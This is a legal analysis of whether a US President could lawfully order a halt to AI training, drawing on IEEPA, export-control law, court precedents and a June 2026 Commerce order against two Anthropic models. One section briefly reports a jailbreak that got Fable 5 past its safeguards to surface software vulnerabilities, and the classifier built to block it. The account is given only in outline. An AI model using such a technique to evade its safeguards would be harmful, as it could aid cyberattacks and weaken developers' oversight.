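Congress has also excluded some subjects from IEEPA. The President may not use it to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994, and courts relied on it in 2020 to block an attempt to ban a piece of software.

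In August 2020 President Trump issued an order under IEEPA against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. The Commerce Department then listed the transactions it would forbid, including offering the app in app stores and hosting its data. The foreign interest was clear. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos. Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, finding that it probably amounted to indirect regulation of informational materials. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, blocked the wider set of restrictions in a suit by three TikTok creators. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions on 7 December.

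These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and President Biden withdrew the order in 2021 before any appeals court reached a final decision. They still show how broadly courts can read "indirectly": under that reading, a President cannot avoid the exemption by banning the servers instead of the speech that travels through them.

IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers imports and exports, so it does not protect a training run that takes in nothing from abroad and sends nothing out. But such a run is also the least likely to involve the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. If the government relied on foreign datasets, or on foreign customers waiting for the finished model, the developer could reply that those are exempt exchanges of information. As for the model itself, the government could answer that Treasury Department sanctions rules have long denied the exemption to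 material that does not yet fully exist, such as a model halfway through training. No court has settled whether a model's weights are informational materials at all. A foreign stake in the company or its machines would be a safer basis for the order than foreign data.

### Ending an emergency

IEEPA's powers last as long as the emergency does, and Congress finds emergencies very hard to end. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses end one by a resolution that did not need the President's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change legal rights without presenting a measure to the President, so in 1985 Congress changed the procedure to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed both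 resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

An emergency also lapses after a year if the President does not renew it, but Presidents usually do. Roberts noted in *Learning Resources* that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis. So a 90-day limit in a halt order would not prevent the President from keeping the emergency in force and issuing another halt the day after the first expired. Members of Congress who objected would in practice need two-thirds of each house to stop him. Roberts treated this as a reason to read the grant narrowly, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, warned that once a power is read into a statute, Congress may find it almost impossible to take back.

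### What the tariff decision means for a halt

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then taxed imports from nearly every country. He relied on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation". The government conceded that a President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the tariffs were lawful only if the statute authorised them.

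Only parts of Roberts's opinion had majority support. Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Neil Gorsuch, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined him in holding that the power to tax belongs to Congress and that a power to "regulate" imports does not include it. "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in IEEPA, and none of the others concerns raising revenue. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part that applies the major questions doctrine. Kagan, writing for herself, Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. She combined the nine verbs with the eleven kinds of transaction that follow them, counted 99 permitted actions, and found that 98 had nothing to do with revenue, so tariffs would have been the only exception. Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. They accepted the doctrine in general but thought Congress had clearly authorised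 tariffs, and in any case would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs.

Both sides quoted Jackson's *Youngstown* concurrence. In the part of his opinion that only three Justices supported, Roberts cited Jackson's remark that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies as a reason to reject an exception for emergency statutes. Kavanaugh cited a footnote in which Jackson observed that Congress may delegate more freely over external affairs than internal ones. In these passages, the Justices used Jackson to decide how generously to read a statute, which comes before deciding which of his categories applies.

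A halt order avoids the problem that led the Court to strike down the tariffs, because it raises no money and "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs. The majority insisted that tariffs differ from IEEPA's other powers "in kind, not degree", which leaves outright bans permitted. As examples of proper use, it cited an order that blocked diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and another that barred dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. If the verbs were the only issue, a court would easily uphold the IEEPA order.

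But the same majority described the nine verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company that trains a model in Texas for American customers fits neither description. The Court did not need that sentence to reach its result, since everyone agreed that imports are foreign commerce, and it declined to define the outer limits of the power over importation. Still, six Justices joined it, and a developer challenging the halt would cite it prominently.

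The Justices would also divide differently over the major questions doctrine if the order were domestic. Kavanaugh counted six who would not apply it in foreign affairs: the three dissenters, and the three who do not accept the doctrine anywhere. In a domestic case, the dissenters' foreign-affairs exception would not help the President, and they would join the three other Justices who accept the doctrine, making six. A dispute over a halt order would therefore be largely about whether it is a foreign-affairs measure. Kavanaugh defended the tariffs partly on the ground that they did not apply to goods made in America, whereas the IEEPA order applies almost entirely to things made there.

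Thomas voted to uphold the tariffs, but he would be an especially uncertain vote for the government in a case about a training halt. In a separate dissent, he argued that Congress may delegate its power over foreign trade because importing is a privilege. In his view, Congress may not delegate the power to make rules that set the conditions for taking away life, liberty or property, however clearly it does so, and those rules include regulations of interstate commerce. A ban on domestic training, backed by IEEPA's penalties of up to 20 years in prison, looks very much like such a rule. He could therefore reject a halt even if the statute's words allowed it.

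The Justices who apply the doctrine also disagree about how clear a statute must be. Gorsuch requires clear words in order to protect Congress's power, while Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context and would accept less obvious clues. Under Barrett's approach, IEEPA offers some support for a halt, because the power to ban is explicit and only the foreign link needs interpretation. A President who limited the halt to runs on foreign-owned machines and tied it to a documented campaign of theft by a foreign state would have a respectable claim to category one. The sample order probably would not, because it lacks those limits.

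### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Some lawyers also mention section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, because it lets the President close communications facilities. LawAI ranks the part that applies in a national emergency among the less promising options. It allows him to close radio stations and any device that emits electromagnetic radiation and would work as a navigational aid at more than five miles. Chips in a data centre do not qualify. A second part covers facilities for wire communication and requires a proclamation that there is a war or a threat of war. A President might use it to cut a data centre's outside connections, but training can continue on machines that communicate only with each other, so even a lawful order might not halt a run.

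### Where an order goes when its statute fails

A halt order may still be lawful if the statute cited for it does not authorise it. The government can argue that the President had his own power to issue the order, and the court then has to decide whether the order belongs in category two or category three. The reason the statute did not authorise the order helps the court decide.

Sometimes a statute does not authorise an order because it deals with something else. If a court held that allocating facilities under the DPA means sharing out scarce resources, it would have established that Congress did not authorise a training ban in that Act, but not that Congress opposed one. Without other evidence, the order would fall into category two. The government's best example is *Dames & Moore*, where the Court held that IEEPA's terms did not authorise the President to suspend private claims against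 Iran but upheld the suspension anyway.

An order that conflicts with a statutory limit is in a worse position. Suppose the President used IEEPA to stop a training run because its developer was importing foreign text, and a court held that the exemption for informational materials applied. Congress would then have considered the subject and denied the President power over it, at least under IEEPA. The same reasoning applies if he skips a finding that Congress required or takes possession of a data centre after Congress let the requisition power lapse, although a lapse is weaker evidence than an express prohibition. Jackson put the steel seizure in category three for similar reasons.

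Citing no statute in the order would not help the President, as it did not help Truman. A court reviewing the order would still consider the DPA, IEEPA and the export-control laws.

One order can also fall into more than one category. Under the IEEPA order, the statute might cover a training run on computers leased from a foreign company, but it would not cover a run with no foreign interest. A court could uphold the halt of the first run and then have to decide whether the President had any other power to halt the second.

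## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

The closest real example of a halt order applied to finished models rather than training. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company withdrew both worldwide within hours. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which the Commerce Department licenses exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The sample export order would rest on the same Act, so the weak points in Lutnick's letter help show which version of that order a court might accept.

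### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. In it, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

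The licence requirement covered foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Lawyers call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter because it informs one company, without public rulemaking, that it now needs an export licence. The Department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

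Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved Lutnick's right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

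The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the government's position was that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026).

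Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and this revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

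Anthropic's account is easier to check because the company named the models it tested. But a court could decide whether ECRA covers the use of a model without deciding who was right about the jailbreak. A grave danger would help the Department make the findings its rules require, but it would not make using a model an export.

### The two legal grounds

The letter first cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to control exports of certain emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The text, as reproduced by FindLaw, allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does.

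The section, however, applies to technology the government has already identified through an interagency process. The agencies must consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States, and the process must include a public comment period. The word "interim" seems to let the Department act before it has written a final regulation, but not before anyone has identified the technology. Government lawyers could object that an interim control is of little use if it has to wait for public comment. That is a fair point about the provision's purpose, but the text still ties interim controls to identified technology.

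On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the factual basis of the order. Kessler told the House committee in July that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications receive. His answer concerned a different review, so it left open whether anyone had identified the two models under section 4817.

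Section 4817 also forbids the Department to control technology covered by IEEPA's exemptions, which include one for informational materials. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats that exemption as limiting IEEPA but not the export regulations. But the section the Department invoked incorporates the exemption, so a challenger could use much the same argument that defeated the TikTok restrictions. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued on 23 June, has already argued that the models' outputs are informational materials.

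The letter's other ground was regulation 744.22(b), one of the Export Administration Regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security issues under ECRA. It does not depend on the identification process. Under its text, the Bureau may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The regulation defines military-intelligence users as intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed services. The Bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement comes close to a ban.

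The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Bureau some factual basis for finding a risk. But it finds no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The government could answer that the regulation also covers diversion, and that a user in Toronto might pass what he learned to Beijing, but if that possibility were enough, the regulation's list of countries would do very little to limit the Bureau's authority.

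### Whether using a model exports it

Both grounds require an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer (a transfer within a foreign country). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner. It also covers deemed exports, which are releases of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. U.S. citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

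"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a person releases technology or source code by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or by exchanging it with a foreign person in speech or writing. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is a South Korean citizen, the law treats this as an export to South Korea, even if the design never leaves the building.

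Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer. The weights, source code and design details stay on the server. *Harvard Law Review* therefore finds it "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release of the model. It cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The Department had also reassured companies about remote computing for years. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity was not sending its customers any goods, software or technology, so the service fell outside the regulations. The provider did not have to check customers' nationality, which Anthropic found impossible in 2026. According to Nixon Peabody (2011), a 2011 opinion found that cloud companies do not become deemed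 exporters by employing foreign IT staff. The Bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that letting foreigners use software on an American server does not export the software.

These opinions help Anthropic's side but do not settle the matter. The 2014 opinion added that there "may be export of technology" in such an arrangement. The customers in the 2009 opinion were storing their own data or running programs on it, whereas a language model writes something new in reply. The Bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also warns companies not to treat an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations. A court could still use the opinions as evidence of how the Department understood its own power before June 2026.

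The government has a better argument based on the models' answers. Rozenshtein points out that information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks, may count as technology even when a model produced it. The user plainly receives that information, so it has been released. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole, without identifying which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. Most answers are unrelated to any such item. To justify banning all foreign use, the Department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, so the dispute over the jailbreak matters legally.

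Another argument relies on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract its models' abilities this way. The government could argue that providing enough answers amounts to transferring the model, and ECRA directs the President to prohibit "unauthorized technology transfers to foreign persons", whether they are in the United States or abroad.

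*Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The comparison is good for foreign users inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. Even for users abroad, distillation requires a very large number of queries, so the possibility of distillation supports limits on bulk use much better than a ban on a Canadian who wants help with a contract.

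### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

If a court accepted that using the models was an export and that the Department had made the necessary findings, the June order would belong in category one. ECRA gives its powers to the President, and the Secretary exercises them on his behalf. If using the models was not an export, ECRA would not support the order, and the court would have to ask what Congress wanted.

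The most relevant evidence is the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that the U.S. House had passed five months earlier, on 12 January 2026. It would let the Department regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud service, if the Secretary decides that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The vote was 369 to 22, after less than 14 minutes of debate, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

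Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgment that the Department did not yet have this power. The drafting supports that reading, because the bill adds remote access as a separate item alongside export, re-export and in-country transfer instead of clarifying the meaning of "export". It then inserts remote access throughout the Act, including in the penalty provisions. The Congressional Research Service's summary, which appears in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, describes the bill as broadening the scope of the export-control system.

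The government can reply that legislators often write into law a power an agency may already have, to remove doubt and discourage lawsuits. A member could have voted for the bill while believing that ECRA already covered some kinds of remote access, and the short debate leaves little evidence of what most members thought. Still, confirming an existing power would hardly require adding a new category to every part of the Act, so the bill is better evidence that the power was missing than that it already existed.

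The order does not fall into category three merely because Congress has not granted the power. The House refused the President seizure powers in 1947, but in 2026 it voted to give the executive branch the power that Lutnick would later claim. The Senate had not voted on the bill, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026. One house's approval cannot authorise an order, but it is hard to describe as opposition. On this evidence alone, a ban on remote access would fall into category two.

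The argument for category three is stronger if it relies on the law Congress did pass. If the Department used section 4817 without identifying the models or allowing public comment, it ignored a procedure Congress prescribed for this kind of control. Justice Clark would have held the President to that procedure however serious the danger. The government would then need regulation 744.22(b) to support the whole order, including its application to people with no link to the listed countries.

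The Department went further in November 2026, when it issued a regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). If the House bill was still pending by then, the Department evidently thought existing law already gave it at least part of the power the bill would grant. The Department's opinion doesn't give it that power, but a rule aimed at one country whose military intelligence the regulations already name would be easier to defend than the June letter.

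### Applying the same law to a training run

The sample export order avoids the hardest question about the June letter because it covers a company's staff, who may see things that a model's users never see. An engineer who reads the training program sees source code, which the definition of a deemed export specifically mentions. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. ECRA also expressly directs the President to stop unauthorised transfers of technology to foreign persons inside the United States.

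An is-informed letter under regulation 744.22(b) can cover any item subject to the export regulations, and most things in the United States are, so the weights do not have to be on the government's list of controlled items. The Biden administration added certain weights to that list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The regulations make exceptions for published software and the results of fundamental research. These might cover a university project that intended to publish everything, but they would not cover a company's secret weights.

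The Department would still have to choose whom to exclude. A deemed export to a foreign engineer counts as an export to that engineer's country, and regulation 744.22(b) lists China but not France. An order covering staff from the listed countries, with evidence that their military intelligence services were seeking the weights, would have a good claim to category one. An order covering every foreign employee would again depend on the argument that anyone might pass the technology on. Section 4817 has no list of countries and could support the wider order, but only after the agencies had identified the technology.

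Even the narrower order could stop a training run. A large run needs people who can find faults in the code, replace failed machines and decide what to do when the model stops improving. If several of them are foreign nationals, the company has to remove their access at once and may not have enough qualified Americans to replace them. Rozenshtein made a similar point about the June letter, warning that controls on the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's partial exemption of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and he lifted the remaining controls four days later.

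A company can usually find out its engineers' citizenship, even if it can't do so for millions of customers. If it can continue the training run without its foreign engineers, the order would delay the run by a few days, or not at all if the company had planned for it. A President therefore could not rely on such an order to halt training for 90 days.

A developer whose staff are all US persons would have nothing to license. It could train a model of any size on American computers without exporting anything, provided that no foreign person outside the company received the code or the weights either. ECRA does regulate some things that Americans do without exporting an item, but the U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President* limits that power to specific subjects:

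- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical and biological weapons;
- plants for making chemical weapons precursors;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects;
- foreign military, security and intelligence services.

Training an AI model in the United States for American customers is not on the list. If the Department sent a letter telling a developer to stop such training, the letter would fall outside category one. The developer would also argue for category three, because Congress considered which activities of Americans the export-control system should cover and chose only a few. The government would answer that Congress wrote the list in 2018 with weapons and foreign governments in mind and made no decision about AI training.

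## Judging an order when Congress has been silent

If no statute authorises a halt and none forbids it, the government's lawyers will argue that the order falls into Jackson's category two. For an order that claims no statutory basis, they would have to argue this from the start. Jackson gave little guidance on how to decide such cases, so lawyers usually turn to Justice William Rehnquist's opinion in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which upheld a presidential act that no statute specifically authorised.

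### The two halves of Dames & Moore

Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency under IEEPA and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, then sued Iran for about $3.4 million because its subsidiary had not been paid for studying sites for a planned Iranian nuclear power plant. The trial court attached property belonging to Iranian banks, meaning it set the property aside to pay any judgment the company might win.

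Carter's government reached an agreement with Iran on 19 January 1981, and Iran released the hostages the next day. The United States promised to cancel the attachments, end the lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a new international tribunal. Carter cancelled the attachments and ordered the frozen assets moved. In February his successor, Ronald Reagan, suspended the lawsuits. Dames & Moore challenged both steps and lost on both, but for different reasons.

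The attachments were the easier half of the case. IEEPA lets the President "nullify" rights in foreign-owned property and "compel" its transfer, and Rehnquist refused to read those words out of the statute. Carter's action therefore fell into Jackson's category one, where the company bore a heavy burden of persuasion that it could not meet.

The lawsuits were harder, because a legal claim exists apart from any property a court has attached to satisfy it. Rehnquist held that IEEPA did not authorise the President to suspend claims. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which tells the President to use whatever means short of war he thinks necessary to free citizens wrongly held abroad. Rehnquist declined to treat that Act as specific authority either. Its wording might have covered the suspension, but the Congress that passed it was concerned with countries that refused to recognise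 the citizenship of naturalised Americans.

Rehnquist still gave both statutes some weight because he thought their "general tenor" showed that Congress accepted broad presidential discretion in dealing with hostile foreign states. He also pointed to past practice. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments without asking the Senate, including at least ten times since 1952, and one of those settlements was an $80 million agreement with China. In 1949 Congress had created a commission to distribute the money from a settlement with Yugoslavia and from any future settlements, and it had repeatedly amended that law to fit later deals. Rehnquist took this as approval of the practice. He added that Congress had held hearings on the Iranian agreement but had not passed even a resolution against it.

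Rehnquist also loosened Jackson's scheme, writing that executive acts do not fall neatly into "one of three pigeonholes" but lie "at some point along a spectrum" between explicit authorisation and explicit prohibition. He thought this especially true of responses to international crises, which Congress can hardly foresee in detail. A court reviewing an order halting AI training could therefore treat weak evidence of Congress's wishes as moving the order slightly towards one end of the spectrum, without deciding that the evidence settles the category.

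The Court ended its opinion by warning against reading it broadly. It upheld this suspension because it was "a necessary incident to the resolution of a major foreign policy dispute" and because Congress had acquiesced, but it did not hold that Presidents have a general power to settle claims. In *Medellín*, the Court later refused to extend the argument from past practice to a President's attempt to enforce an international judgment in state courts.

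*Dames & Moore* may not really be a case about congressional silence. Bradley and Morrison (2012), in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, describe claims settlement as a likely example of a practice that Congress has clearly approved by implication, which would put the President's power at its height. If they are right, the government's favourite precedent for category two is close to category one. A President without a statute like the 1949 Act has a weaker case than Reagan had.

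### A checklist for the no-statute order

The opinion and its facts suggest four questions to ask about an order that no statute authorises:

- Do related statutes point the same way?
- Have Presidents long done this kind of thing with Congress's knowledge?
- Has Congress given any sign of opposition?
- Do the people who lose something get a substitute?

The government could cite the DPA, IEEPA and ECRA as related statutes that together show Congress is willing to give Presidents strong powers over industry and technology when national security is at stake. Vinson defended the steel seizure in much this way. But the 1949 Act concerned the very practice in dispute in *Dames & Moore*, and none of these three statutes concerns stopping research at home. Each also applies only under certain conditions, such as a shortage, a foreign interest or an export. Developers would argue that Congress meant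 those conditions to mark the limits of the President's power, as Jackson argued about the labour and procurement laws of his day.

The reason for the halt could strengthen the government's argument. Rehnquist thought that Congress's failure to delegate a power was especially weak evidence that it disapproved of the president's action in foreign policy and national security. If a foreign army had just stolen model weights from several American companies, the halt would look more like Carter's response to Tehran than it would after an accident in a California laboratory.

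Whether Congress has opposed a halt depends mostly on its AI laws and spending, but also on how much time it has had to act. Congress did nothing about the steel seizure in the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, although Truman had invited it to overrule him, and the majority did not count that inaction in his favor. In *Dames & Moore*, more than five months passed between the agreement with Iran and the decision. A 90-day halt could expire before a committee had finished work on a bill. Silence during the halt would therefore be very weak evidence that Congress had acquiesced, and the government would need evidence from before the halt.

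The no-statute order does badly on the last question. The companies suing Iran could no longer pursue their claims in American courts, but they got a tribunal whose awards were binding and enforceable in any country's courts. Alan Morrison notes in *The Sounds of Silence* (2013) that the deal also guaranteed a way to collect the money, so it was far from certain that the claimants were worse off. The Supreme Court left open the possibility that a company that didn't recover its full loss could seek compensation from the United States.

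An AI developer would get nothing comparable for three months of idle chips and a lost lead over its competitors. It could sue for compensation, but in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property. A claim over a 90-day ban on one use of a data centre seems weaker. The President could improve his position by renting the idle machines for government work, if Congress had appropriated money he could use for that.

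### Looking for a practice of halting private technology

Past practice is the order's weakest point. The government would need a long series of earlier orders stopping lawful private work, comparable to the land withdrawals in *Midwest Oil*. The obvious candidates all relied on a statute, and this order has none.

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar stopped new deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and the Pacific for six months. He halted work on 33 wells that already had permits and froze new permits. He acted under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which provides for suspending any operation under a federal lease or permit that threatens serious harm to life, property or the environment. The moratorium applied to companies drilling in the federal seabed with federal permission.

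In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), businesses that served the rigs sued, and Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June. He accepted that the power to suspend drilling existed but found that Salazar had probably used it arbitrarily. Salazar's report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet, yet the moratorium began at 500. Eight of the experts he had consulted publicly rejected a blanket ban. There was also no sign that he had considered suspending rigs one at a time until they met new safety rules. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium, and Salazar issued a new one on 12 July.

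AI developers could use Feldman's question against an agency that halted every large training run because one company's model had escaped. Supporters of the drilling moratorium used aviation to argue the opposite. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the group's lawyer David Guest argued that if a 747 failed and crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why.

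The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a whole fleet because Congress has given it power to issue immediate orders in a safety emergency. An airliner also needs federal certification before it may carry passengers. In March 2019, after two crashes abroad, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for American airlines and anyone else flying it in American airspace. The order lasted until November 2020. But courts have held the agency to the limits of its authority. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA had wrongly barred foreign-registered DC-10s in 1979, because a treaty and the aviation statute required it to respect their home countries' safety certificates.

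The closest scientific parallel is the 2014 pause in gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen better at causing disease or spreading. The U.S. Government's notice of the pause (2014) named no statute. It withheld new federal money from experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The U.S. Government's answers to common questions (2014) explained that work under federal contracts had stopped, while the pause was voluntary for work under existing grants. Officials had first identified 18 projects that might be affected. The government only encouraged scientists without federal money to join the pause. No court ruled that it could have gone further.

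That funding pause would support the federal-resources order but not the no-statute order. It may even weaken the case for the no-statute order, because officials who feared a pandemic asked private laboratories to stop instead of ordering them to, though they may have thought a request was enough. Even funding pauses were rare, as Shea (2014) noted in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a report for Congress. Since 2001 the government had generally dealt with the possible misuse of biological research through guidance and case-by-case review.

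The 2025 halt to wind-energy approvals came closer to a halt ordered without a statute. In a memorandum on his first day back in office, President Trump used the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act to withdraw offshore areas from new wind leasing. In a separate part, he told agencies to stop issuing permits and other approvals for wind projects on land and at sea until they had completed a review. The passage that Saris (2025) quotes in *New York v. Trump* cites no statute for this second instruction. The instruction was addressed to federal agencies, but it also stopped private developers, who could not build without the approvals.

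On 8 December 2025, Judge Patti Saris struck down the agencies' freeze. The agencies argued that they had merely followed the President's direction, but she held that they still had to give reasons. She noted their concession that his direction was the "sole factor" they had considered (Joselow and Plumer, 2025, *Federal Judge Finds Trump's Halt on Wind Energy Is Illegal*). She also found that an indefinite freeze broke the statutory rule that agencies must conclude matters within a reasonable time. The government dropped its appeal in June 2026 (Harvard EELP, *Federal Court Vacates Wind Energy Authorization Pause*), so the ruling stands.

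Two of these halts, the research pause and the freeze on wind permits, named no statute. Both worked through something the government already controlled, its own money or a permit that Congress required. An American company training a model on its own computers needs no federal money or permit of that kind. The wind case is also poor evidence of acquiescence, because Frankfurter looked for a practice "never before questioned" and Saris cites earlier lawsuits over pauses in oil and gas leasing, deportations and drilling in a national forest.

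The government's best precedent may be the much older presidential practice of controlling foreign telegraph cables. From the 1870s Presidents claimed the power to set conditions on landing these cables on American shores, although no statute gave it to them. In 1920 Woodrow Wilson sent the Navy to stop Western Union from landing one at Miami. The practice is useful to the government because Presidents controlled a private technology for decades, but it does not offer much support for a ban on training in Texas because the cables crossed the national border. A federal court in New York also denied the government an injunction against Western Union, and in May 1921 Congress passed a law requiring a presidential licence for such cables.

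### Whether inaction can prove anything

Alan Morrison, who represented the immigrant who won *INS v. Chadha*, thinks courts should draw no conclusion from Congress's failure to act. He bases his constitutional argument on that case, in which the Court gave no legal effect to one house's vote to overturn an executive decision. If a recorded vote by one house cannot change anyone's rights, he argues, a failure to vote cannot either. Otherwise, members who opposed a presidential power could undermine it by having someone introduce a bill to grant it and then making sure the bill failed.

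He also doubts that courts can read silence accurately. They would have to decide which earlier acts were similar enough, how many were needed and how many members had known about them. Most people in Congress care more about results than legal authority, and no member was likely to object publicly to getting the hostages home. A member who did object could support a resolution with no legal force or a bill that the President would veto. If a president halted AI training, a senator who feared AI might welcome the pause and keep quiet about its legality, while an opponent might decide that 90 days was too short to be worth contesting.

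Morrison's argument would also stop the developers from using a failed bill authorising halts in the way the *Youngstown* majority used the 1947 vote on seizures. A court would instead have to ask what kind of act the President had performed. He thinks Truman's order was unlawful largely because it resembled legislation, and that *Dames & Moore* was rightly decided because an agreement with a foreign government looks more like executive work. He concedes that this is "not entirely satisfactory". His distinction puts the no-statute order with Truman's, since it sets a rule for the future conduct of private companies at home.

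Bradley and Morrison (Trevor Morrison, a different scholar) agree with much of the practical criticism. Courts often assume that Congress will defend its powers against the President, but its members tend to be more loyal to their parties than to Congress, and any bill must get past many obstacles. They conclude that courts should keep the idea of acquiescence but set a high standard for finding it. They would look for positive evidence of what Congress thinks, including nonbinding resolutions and other nonbinding statements. They would not let a few isolated objections defeat a decades-long practice.

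Bradley's later essay *Doing Gloss* explains why practice might count. Presidents and members of Congress also swear to uphold the Constitution, so their shared reading of it deserves some respect. The text often gives judges little guidance. Arrangements that have lasted probably work tolerably well, and people rely on them. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), a case about appointments made while the Senate was in recess, the Supreme Court held that three-quarters of a century of settled practice was long enough to carry great weight.

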